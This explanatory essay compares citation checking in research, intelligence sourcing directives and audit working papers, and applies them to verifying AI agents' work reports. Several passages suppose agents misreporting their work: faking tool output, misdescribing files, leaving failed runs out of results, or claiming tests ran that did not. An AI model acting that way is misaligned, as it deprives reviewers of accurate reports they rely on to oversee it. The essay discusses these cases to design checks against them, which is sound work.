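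None of these developer studies reports how often reviewers open the files, logs or test runs linked in an agent's pull request. A code-hosting service could measure this by recording which linked artifacts each reviewer opened before approving the change. The most useful figure would be the share of pull requests in which at least one reviewer opened the evidence for a given claim, because an average per reviewer could hide the fact that one careful person does all of a team's checking. The service would also need to account for reviewers who download the code and run the tests themselves, which is a better check than opening a log but leaves no click to record.

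### What researchers say about checking citations

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about how they check references for *GHOSTCITE* and received 94 valid responses. They found that 41.5 per cent of authors admitted copying bibliography entries without checking them, and 76.7 per cent of reviewers said that they didn't check references thoroughly. The true shares could be higher, because respondents may be unwilling to admit to careless work. But the reviewers' figure may also include people who do some checking, such as looking up five doubtful references out of 40.

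In the same study, Xu and colleagues ran a program that searched for the title in each of 2.2 million citations, taken from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security published from 2020 to 2025. The program could not match 2,530 citations. A team of 16 people checked these by hand over about a month and confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers. The share of papers with at least one invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89 per cent in 2020–2024 to 1.61 per cent in 2025.

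Only about one citation in 3,000 was invalid, which seems hard to reconcile with the survey. One explanation is that authors can copy an entry for a real paper without checking it, and the entry will usually be right. The program also compared only titles, so the low rate doesn't show that authors or reviewers checked whether the sources supported the claims.

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers, six from AI and six from human-computer interaction, and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience about checking citations. The interviewed reviewers considered citations important but gave checking them a low priority. They verified only some citations, and they differed in which ones they chose. Two reviewers of the same paper could therefore check different citations, but both could still skip one that was wrong.

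Conferences give reviewers little guidance on checking citations. Fang and colleagues read the 2026 review guidelines of six leading venues. Only the guidelines for ICLR, an AI conference, explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and they didn't specify how many. None of the six explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim. In the survey, reviewers' checking habits were associated with whether they knew what the guidelines said. Clearer instructions might lead to more checks, but reviewers who already check carefully may also be more likely to read the guidelines.

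## Sourcing rules in intelligence analysis

Analysts in US intelligence agencies work under written rules on which statements need a source and what they must tell readers about that source. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues these rules as numbered directives. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the reasoning that analysts build on their sources. The Belfer Center (2024) traces the rules to a 2004 act that followed the 11 September attacks and the failed assessments of Iraq's weapons. ODNI issued the first versions of both directives in 2007 and replaced them in January 2015.

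As of July 2026, FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still has those 2015 versions. ODNI has since made minor amendments to Directive 203, such as requiring yearly training in the standards. ODNI's archived *Intelligence Community Directives* states that the policies are under review, so both texts could change.

### Citations, descriptors and summary statements

Directive 206 applies to types of report that ODNI has put on a central list and that convey assessments based mostly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information. The directive gives analysts three main ways to describe their sources.

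| Element | Contents | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote with the source's originator, identifier, title, date and page | Whenever the text names a source or a specific part of the analysis depends on one |
| Source descriptor | Factors that affect the quality of one source, such as its access, age or possible bias | With the citation, preferably in the main text |
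| Source summary statement | Strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which corroborate or conflict with each other | Strongly encouraged, above all for complex products |

A citation should lead to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. If a reader who opened the source wouldn't see why it matters, the writer has to explain why in the text. In the warm-up report, the row in runs.csv that connects run 17 with its commit would need such an explanation, because it contains no loss value.

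Analysts can list background reading separately, but they may not use a numbered endnote for a document that only adds context. This keeps irrelevant sources from padding the evidence and protects what language model researchers call citation precision.

In a crisis, the directive lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with the sources within 30 days. Agencies can also ask ODNI to exempt a type of product, and they remove all sourcing before they publish a product for the general public. For a source that may change or vanish, such as a web post or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a record for at least a year. If a product's judgments have a stated period of validity, the agency must keep the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter, so the requirement for a ten-year forecast ends after five years.

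### Information, assumptions and judgments

Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish what their sources reported from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. The tags in *GenProve* also mark inferences, but none marks assumptions.

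When analysts express a probability in words, they must choose from two fixed sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 |

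Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. For example, an analyst who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that its chance of landing heads is roughly even. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could take "high confidence" to mean that the event is very likely.

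### Three statements about a depot

Suppose that an analyst drafts this paragraph about an invented army depot:

> Six fuel lorries entered the Halden depot on 3 May. The brigade there will move within two weeks. No convoy used the coast road between 4 and 9 May.

All three sentences read as established facts, and none has a source. Following the two directives, the analyst might rewrite them like this:

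> We judge that the brigade at the Halden depot will probably move within two weeks. A guard who saw the deliveries and has not reported before said that six fuel lorries entered the depot on 3 May.¹ A partner service reports that the brigade has cancelled its drivers' leave,² and a local newspaper that it has ordered railway wagons.³ We have low confidence in this judgment because we have only two reports on the brigade itself and assume that it is not preparing for an exercise. If it is, we would expect it to order the wagons back within days. Three satellite images taken between 4 and 9 May show no convoy on the coast road,⁴ but one could have passed between them.

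The first sentence now presents the delivery as something a guard said. The words about what he saw and his lack of earlier reports are the source descriptor. With every part treated as unclassified for simplicity, the endnote would look something like this:

```
1. (U) Northern Office; report NO-2231; "Deliveries at Halden";
   4 May; page 2; extract unclassified; report unclassified.
```

The second sentence is an inference, so the analyst labels it as a judgment and states its likelihood. Both reports need an endnote because the judgment depends on both. The analyst also states the assumption about an exercise and names an event that would change the analyst's mind. ODNI also expects analysts to assess plausible alternatives, so a longer product would examine the exercise as an alternative explanation.

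A negative statement needs evidence that the search was thorough enough to have found the thing if it were there, but neither directive has a special rule for this. Under the general rules, the analyst still has to cite the images, and the descriptor can cover technical limits on what they show. Suppose that a convoy would be visible on the road for two hours at some point in the six days, and that the three images are many hours apart. The chance that any of them shows it is 3 × 2 / 144, or about 4 per cent, so the images are very weak evidence that no convoy passed, even though the citation is accurate.

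### Public, commercial and AI-generated sources

The newspaper in the example also falls under a later standard, ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and it applies to reports based only on open sources and to analysis that combines all kinds of sources.

The standard distinguishes publicly available information, such as a news article, from commercially available information, such as a satellite image that a company sells. Pangea Research explains in a guide for practitioners that anyone can look up a public court filing, but checking a finding from a company's database may require a subscription. If the provider is not the original source, the citation should also name who created the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. For instance, a background-check website may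 combine court records with credit files, each with its own errors.

The 2024 version was the first to cover AI. Under it, according to Pangea Research, an analyst cites an AI tool as a source, with enough detail for a reader to judge the tool's contribution. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the model version, the origin of its training data and performance measures such as precision and recall.

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for a generative model. The descriptor names an invented platform and quotes a prompt for a report on Beijing that ends "Include citations from National Geographic." This tells the reader how the text was produced, but a request for citations doesn't show that the articles exist or support the text. Directive 206's preference for the most original source suggests that the analyst should instead open the article, check it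 and cite it directly. The analyst could then describe the model's role separately.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets rules for AI systems. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. They must keep data traceable between a system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must design systems so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI.

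These duties have gaps. A watermark shows that a model was involved but not which sentence came from which report. Most of Directive 505, including the duty to notify recipients, does not apply to an unmodified AI tool that anyone can use for free on the same terms. An analyst using such a tool would still have to follow the sourcing rules for the finished product.

### Reviews and ratings

Directive 203 requires every agency to review its own products against the standards and report to ODNI each year. ODNI runs a wider programme and prepares findings for Congress. These programmes could measure how often products comply, but the reviews that have drawn public attention cover politically disputed reports.

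In February 2026, the CIA retracted or ordered substantial revisions to 19 intelligence reports. Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, writes that the president's Intelligence Advisory Board identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the past decade, and that the CIA agreed after an internal review. The agency said the reports fell short on tradecraft and political independence. It published three of them, on LGBT activists in the Middle East, women in white violent extremism, and contraception during the pandemic.

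A former senior intelligence officer disagrees in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He read the three reports and found that they made clear judgments, cited their reporting and didn't advocate a policy. We can't calculate a compliance rate from the 19 products without knowing how the board chose what to review. They also don't show whether the citations were sound, because a report can cite every source correctly and still be accused of bias.

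In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether two reviewers using the tradecraft standards would give the same product the same marks. According to *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial that introduces the study, single reviewers had poor reliability, and it took a group of at least three to assess a product reliably.

A standard formula shows why groups do better. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

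*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.77. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If they all learned the same mistaken reading of a standard, adding more raters would not correct it. Grading a paper four times with one language model, as in the benchmark of agent-written papers, has the same weakness.

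van Gelder (2019) raises further questions about the scale that ODNI uses for these ratings, including whether reviewers should calculate an overall score at all. Only one of the nine tradecraft standards is mainly about describing sources. A product could therefore earn a high total with poor sourcing, and even a good mark for sourcing wouldn't mean that someone had opened every cited report.

Agreement between raters also doesn't show that the standards improve judgments. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted their norms on the authority of respected insiders, without systematically testing whether the norms work. They suggest that some current practices may make analysis worse, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test, not as evidence that citations do harm. A direct test would give analysts the same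 problems with and without the rules and compare the accuracy of their forecasts.

The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that formal standards can turn tradecraft into a bureaucratic exercise, and that officials now get a growing share of their information from commercial services. ODNI's directives bind the intelligence agencies, so a company that sells AI-written assessments directly to an official doesn't have to follow them.

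### Sources the reader cannot open

An endnote is of little use to a reader who lacks permission to open the report it names. Directive 206 lets analysts leave out parts of an endnote that are more highly classified than the text, as long as someone with the right access can still find the source. It also called for a system that would let readers open the cited sources they have permission to see. A reader who can't open a source has only the descriptor and the summary statement as evidence about it.

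The same can happen with a work report if a manager has no access to the repository or the company's logs. A description such as "test log, written by the test program at commit 3f9a" is more useful to that manager than a link that won't open. But the manager has to trust whoever wrote the description, and an agent can misdescribe files as well as results.

### Two reports with one origin

Circular sourcing occurs when several reports seem to confirm each other but all come from one origin. In the Halden example, the partner service and the newspaper may have spoken to the same officer. Suppose the brigade was as likely to move as not before either report appeared, and each report is three times as likely to appear if a move is coming than if it is not. Two independent reports raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, which the analyst should call "very likely". If the second report only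 repeats the first, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, which the analyst should call "likely".

Under Directive 206, analysts should cite the most original source, which can reveal that two reports lead back to the same person. The summary statement should also identify which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". The provenance details in ICS 206-01 can similarly reveal when data resold by different companies has the same origin. These rules depend on the analyst being able to trace the origin. If a partner service hides its informant's identity or a newspaper doesn't name its source, the analyst should say that the reports might not be independent.

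AI agents can easily create the same problem. If an agent summarizes a test log, copies a figure from the summary into a results table and then cites both the summary and the table, the reader sees two sources for one measurement. An error in that figure would appear in both. Citing the log alone would show the reader that only one test run supports the claim.

### Traceable but unreliable sources

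A citation can lead to the exact page of a report whose author was lying. Source descriptors are meant to warn readers about this, and may cover factors such as motivation, possible bias and deliberate deception. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, the analyst takes the descriptor from the source document and must indicate and justify any substantial change. This stops analysts from quietly making a weak source sound stronger. But if the collecting agency misjudged its informant, the mistake passes into every product that cites the report.

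Work reports could use a similar descriptor to tell the reader who or what wrote each file and whether the agent could have changed it. Readers could then distinguish a log stored where the agent can't change it from a progress note the agent wrote. Because agents can fake tool output, even a protected log may need a warning about which lines the agent could have produced. In auditing, a second person compares each sentence with its source, but neither Directive 203 nor Directive 206 requires this.

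## Cross-referenced working papers in auditing

A second person can compare a statement with its source only if somebody has recorded where the source is. Auditors of company accounts record this in working papers, the notes and copied documents that show what they tested and what they found. Reference codes link the papers, so a reader can trace a figure in the published accounts down to a single invoice.

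### From the accounts to one invoice

Suppose that an invented company, Larkfield Tools, reports that its customers owed it $1,248,300 at the end of 2025. The auditor's file has a lead schedule for this figure, a one-page summary of the amounts that make it up. Each amount then has its own supporting schedule:

```
B     Owed by customers: lead schedule, 31 December 2025
      Customer balances           1,284,300   B1
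      Allowance for bad debts       (36,000)  B2
      In the accounts             1,248,300   A4    ^

B1    Customer balances, from the sales ledger
      Harrow                         18,450   B1.3  x
      139 other customers         1,265,850
      Total                       1,284,300   B     ^ g
```

The codes on the right refer to other pages in the file, and A4 is the page of the accounts that shows the total. The small signs are tick marks, which record what the auditor did with each number. Here ^ means the auditor added up the column, g means the total agrees with the general ledger (the company's main record of its accounts), and x means a test found a difference. Firms choose their own signs, so the file needs a key.

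Harrow's account in the sales ledger contains two unpaid invoices, 4471 for $12,200 and 4498 for $6,250. The auditor asked Harrow directly what it owed, a test called confirmation, and Harrow replied $12,200. The delivery note for invoice 4498 explains the difference. Larkfield dated the invoice 30 December, but Harrow signed for the goods on 3 January. If Harrow owes the money only after delivery, the ledger overstates Harrow's year-end balance by $6,250. Page B1.3 contains the reply, both invoices and the delivery note.

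The auditor did not write to all 140 customers. The eight largest owed $620,000 between them, and the auditor tested every one. From the other 132, who owed $664,300, the auditor took every twelfth name on the list, starting with the fifth. That gave 11 customers, including Harrow, with balances of $62,500 in total. If Harrow's was the only error among them, a simple estimate for the whole group is

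6,250 / 62,500 × 664,300 = $66,430.

One late delivery therefore suggests that total customer balances may be overstated by about 5 per cent, so the auditor would have to test more balances or ask Larkfield to look for similar cases.

A reader can repeat this selection because the file gives the list, the starting point and the interval. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the US standard on audit documentation, calls for these details when an auditor samples at regular intervals. If the auditor tested everything above a certain amount, the file need only describe the scope and identify the full set of documents. A recorded rule also makes it harder to swap an awkward item for an easier one, since anyone can count to the twelfth name. The warm-up report's selection rule for the mean loss, "seed in 1..5", likewise lets a reader repeat the selection and makes swaps harder.

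Readers can follow the codes up from the evidence as well as down to it. The "B" beside the total on page B1 refers the reader back to the lead schedule, and from there to the accounts. If Harrow later corrected its reply, the auditor could follow the codes up from B1.3 to see which figures depend on it. Links in an agent's report usually go only from the claim to the file. If a test log turned out to come from the wrong commit, a list of the claims that cite it would show the reader which other claims to doubt.

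Tick marks would also be useful in work reports, because a link shows where the evidence is but not what anyone did with it. An agent that copied 2.24 from a summary and an agent that recomputed it from five rows could both link to results.csv. A short mark for "copied", "recomputed" or "reran" would distinguish the two cases, provided the log contained the step.

### The experienced-auditor test

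The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard AS 1215 requires an audit file to contain enough information for an experienced auditor "having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the tests, the evidence and the conclusions. The experienced auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone who understands auditing and has studied the company's industry and the accounting issues in it.

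Specifying what the reader knows avoids a problem with the AIS test, whose generic hearer may not know how to read a diff. For a work report, the equivalent reader would be an engineer who knows the programming language and the kind of project but hasn't seen the agent's session. If that engineer can't tell from the files which five runs produced the mean, the record is inadequate, even if the agent could explain it when asked.

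Under AS 1215, if the finished file doesn't show that the auditor performed a test, the auditor must have other persuasive evidence that they did. An oral explanation alone isn't enough, and may only clarify written evidence. An agent's answer to "Did you really run the tests?" should be treated the same way. Completed checklists are also weak evidence. According to the PCAOB's background notes, an auditor who initials the steps of an audit programme (the list of planned tests) should still support them with proper working papers.

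International Standard on Auditing 230 (ISA 230), which many other countries use, has a similar test. Ciferi's *What is audit documentation?* summarises the test as whether an auditor with no prior connection to the audit can understand the file. The two standards differ more in their deadlines than in this test.

| Rule | AS 1215 | ISA 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the final file | Within 14 days of releasing the report | Ordinarily within 60 days of the report's date |
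| Keep the file | Seven years | Ordinarily at least five years |
| Delete papers from the finished file | Never allowed in that period | Never allowed in that period |
| Add papers later | With the date, the person's name and the reason | With a record of the change |

The ISA 230 periods come from *ISA 230 Audit Documentation*, a guide by the training provider Learnsignal. ICAEW's *Audit file assembly* says that the 60 days are a firm limit in the UK and that recent monitoring visits found weaknesses in how firms met these requirements.

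The American limit used to be 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). The 14-day limit already applies to firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024. For other firms, it starts with financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they will first have to meet it in early 2027 for companies that follow the calendar year.

The auditor uses these days to put the file in order. The tests and the supervisors' reviews must be finished before the report comes out. An agent could follow the same rule by saving its logs, results and commit identifiers before it sends the report, then storing them where it can't change them. If it later ran a missing test, the new log would go into the file under its own date. Otherwise a reader couldn't tell a test that supported the report from one that the agent ran after somebody questioned the report.

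### Two directions of testing

The test of Harrow's balance started from the company's records and went back to the source documents. Auditors call this vouching. It finds entries that have no support, such as a sale that never took place, but it can't find a sale that Larkfield forgot to record, because there is no entry to select.

To find missing entries, the auditor starts from the source documents and looks for each one in the records. Auditors usually reserve the word "tracing" for this direction. At Larkfield, the auditor could pick delivery note 8812, for goods that left the warehouse on 29 December, and look for the matching invoice in the sales ledger. If there is none, the ledger omits a sale. The warehouse numbers its delivery notes in order, so a gap in the numbers would also need an explanation, because somebody may have removed a note.

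An agent's report needs both kinds of test.

| Start from | Item selected | What the reader might find |
|---|---|---|
| The report | "All 212 tests passed" | The only test log predates the change |
| The report | "Over five seeds" | The result file has four |
| The result file | Completed runs for seeds 6 and 7 | The report leaves them out |
| The command log | A command that deleted last week's results | The report never mentions it |

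Most verifiers that researchers have built for agents check only whether the files support the report's claims. Checking in the other direction, from the files to the report, requires a rule for which logged actions a report should mention, because reports omit most of them, usually for good reason.

The list of source documents must also be independent of the record under test. An auditor who picks delivery notes from a folder of invoiced orders will never find a delivery that nobody invoiced. Likewise, a reader looking for omitted training runs should start from the computing cluster's list of jobs, because an agent may have left a failed run out of both its result file and its report. Numbering runs consecutively would help, as it does with delivery notes.

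A random sample is likely to catch a common omission but can easily miss a rare one. If 5 per cent of deliveries have no invoice, a sample of 25 delivery notes has about a 72 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance. But if a log of 1,000 commands contains a single harmful deletion, a random sample of 59 has only a 5.9 per cent chance of including it. Searching the log for every deletion is better in that case. Larkfield's auditor did something similar by testing all eight of the largest balances.

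### A second person for every sentence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, cross-references the prose in its reports. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing “Fact-Based” Information* (2019) describes two steps. In the first, called indexing, the team that wrote a report links every sentence to its supporting evidence. Teams once did this with many binders of paper and a marked-up draft, but now do it electronically.

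In the next step, referencing, an analyst who did not help prepare the report checks each link and accepts or rejects each sentence. Even when a link leads to the right document, the referencer must decide whether the evidence is sufficient and credible. GAO's rules for evidence are in its *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, and its reports go through further layers of review. The PCAOB's concept of an experienced auditor is partly based on GAO's work, since the board's original proposal adapted a test from GAO's standard.

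A referencer would accept the first claim of the warm-up report after reading the diff but reject claims 4 and 5 because their evidence is missing or incomplete. The agent could then add the evidence or narrow claim 5 to "None of the five runs with the longer warm-up had a loss spike."

In GAO's procedure, a referencer opens every link, whereas a few casual readers may leave most of them unopened. At two minutes a sentence, checking a report of 1,500 sentences would take 50 hours, but checking five claims about a code change would take ten minutes. A program could compare the simple values first, so that the referencer only has to check the inferences.

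The referencer could also be another model, provided it starts from the files rather than the writer's account of them. Someone from outside the team is less likely to share the writers' assumptions, but a second model may make the same mistakes as the first, as sometimes happened in the banking experiment by Yun and colleagues.

Referencing starts from the sentences in the draft, so, like vouching, it can miss omissions. A referencer could accept every sentence of a report that leaves out the most important finding.

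### What inspectors found in audit files

PCAOB inspectors read working papers and interview the auditors who wrote them. A finding in Part I.A of an inspection report means the inspectors believed the firm issued its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it. Part I.B covers breaches of other standards and rules. The Part I.A rate therefore reflects unsupported conclusions more than missing references.

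The table gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. The 2023 figures come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), and the later ones from Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026).

| Firms | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) | 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46 | 38 | 23 |
| Big Four US firms | 26 | 20 | 8 |
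| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34 | 26 | 13 |
| Other US firms with over 100 listed clients | 53 | 52 | 18 |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 35 | 24 | 26 |

In 2025 the inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Even after the improvement, they judged the evidence insufficient in almost a quarter of these audits, although the profession has detailed rules on documentation and routine internal review. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives rates of 5 per cent for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, but 33 per cent for Grant Thornton and 34 per cent for BDO.

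The inspectors choose many audits for their risk and concentrate on the most difficult parts, so these percentages don't apply to audits in general. A finding also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. For example, Larkfield's figure could be correct even if its auditor had never written to a customer.

The figures may overstate how much audits improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post raises the question of whether the board, under pressure, removed findings that its staff had proposed, but describes any answer as speculative because the process is secret.

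The same post puts the odds that chance explains Ernst & Young's fall from 28 to 5 per cent at 1 in 6,000. The AI model Claude made the calculation and the post's author checked it. Readers have to ask for the working by email, but the result is easy to reproduce roughly. With 64 audits in each year, the percentages correspond to 18 and 3 findings, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives about 1 in 5,800. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient or the selection of audits changed.

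Results elsewhere are mixed. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found significant faults in 23 per cent of 120 files in 2025, down from 34 per cent in 2023. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in an international survey by audit regulators, the share of listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. Auditors of US brokerage firms did far worse than those of listed companies. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66 per cent of the audits inspected in 2025. The faults in auditing revenue generally involved too little testing, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026).

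None of these rates measures the effect of cross-references. PCAOB staff linked the improvement in 2024 to more work in person, better training, more staff at head office and closer supervision. To isolate the effect of the references, researchers could plant errors in a file, have reviewers check it with and without the references, and compare how many errors they find and how long they take.

CPAB also said that firms will have to address additional risks as they adopt AI-enabled tools, but its announcement didn't discuss how to trace AI-written papers to evidence. AS 1215 has no separate rule for such papers, but they still fall under its general rule that the file must show who did the work and who reviewed it. If a model matched the invoices, a useful record would name the model's version, the files it received and the person who checked its matches.

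### Complete files and poor judgement

A file can have every reference in place and still support a bad conclusion. Page B2 of the Larkfield file covers the $36,000 allowance for debts that customers may never pay. Customers more than 90 days late owe $120,000, and Larkfield assumes it will lose 30 per cent of that. The list of late payers agrees with the ledger, the multiplication is right, and the result agrees with the lead schedule.

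But suppose one of those customers owes $80,000 and has just closed its only factory. If Larkfield recovers nothing from that customer and loses 30 per cent of the remaining $40,000, it will lose $92,000. The tick marks show that the auditor checked the arithmetic, but not whether 30 per cent was a sensible assumption. A neat page may make a reviewer less likely to question that assumption.

AS 1215 requires auditors to write down more when a test requires more judgement, so the allowance needs a fuller explanation than the sum of the customer balances. This also keeps the effort of documentation in proportion, and an agent could write a line about the new warm-up value and a page about why the loss spikes stopped. The file must also include any information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter, along with disagreements within the team. A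 note about the closed factory would have to stay in the file even if the auditor accepted the 30 per cent.

The rule on contradictory information covers only what the auditor has identified. An auditor who never asked about the late payers would have no contradictory information to file. Similarly, an agent that searched only the runs it expected to be smooth could provide a complete set of links that show no spike, and a reviewer would have to ask which other runs it had looked at.
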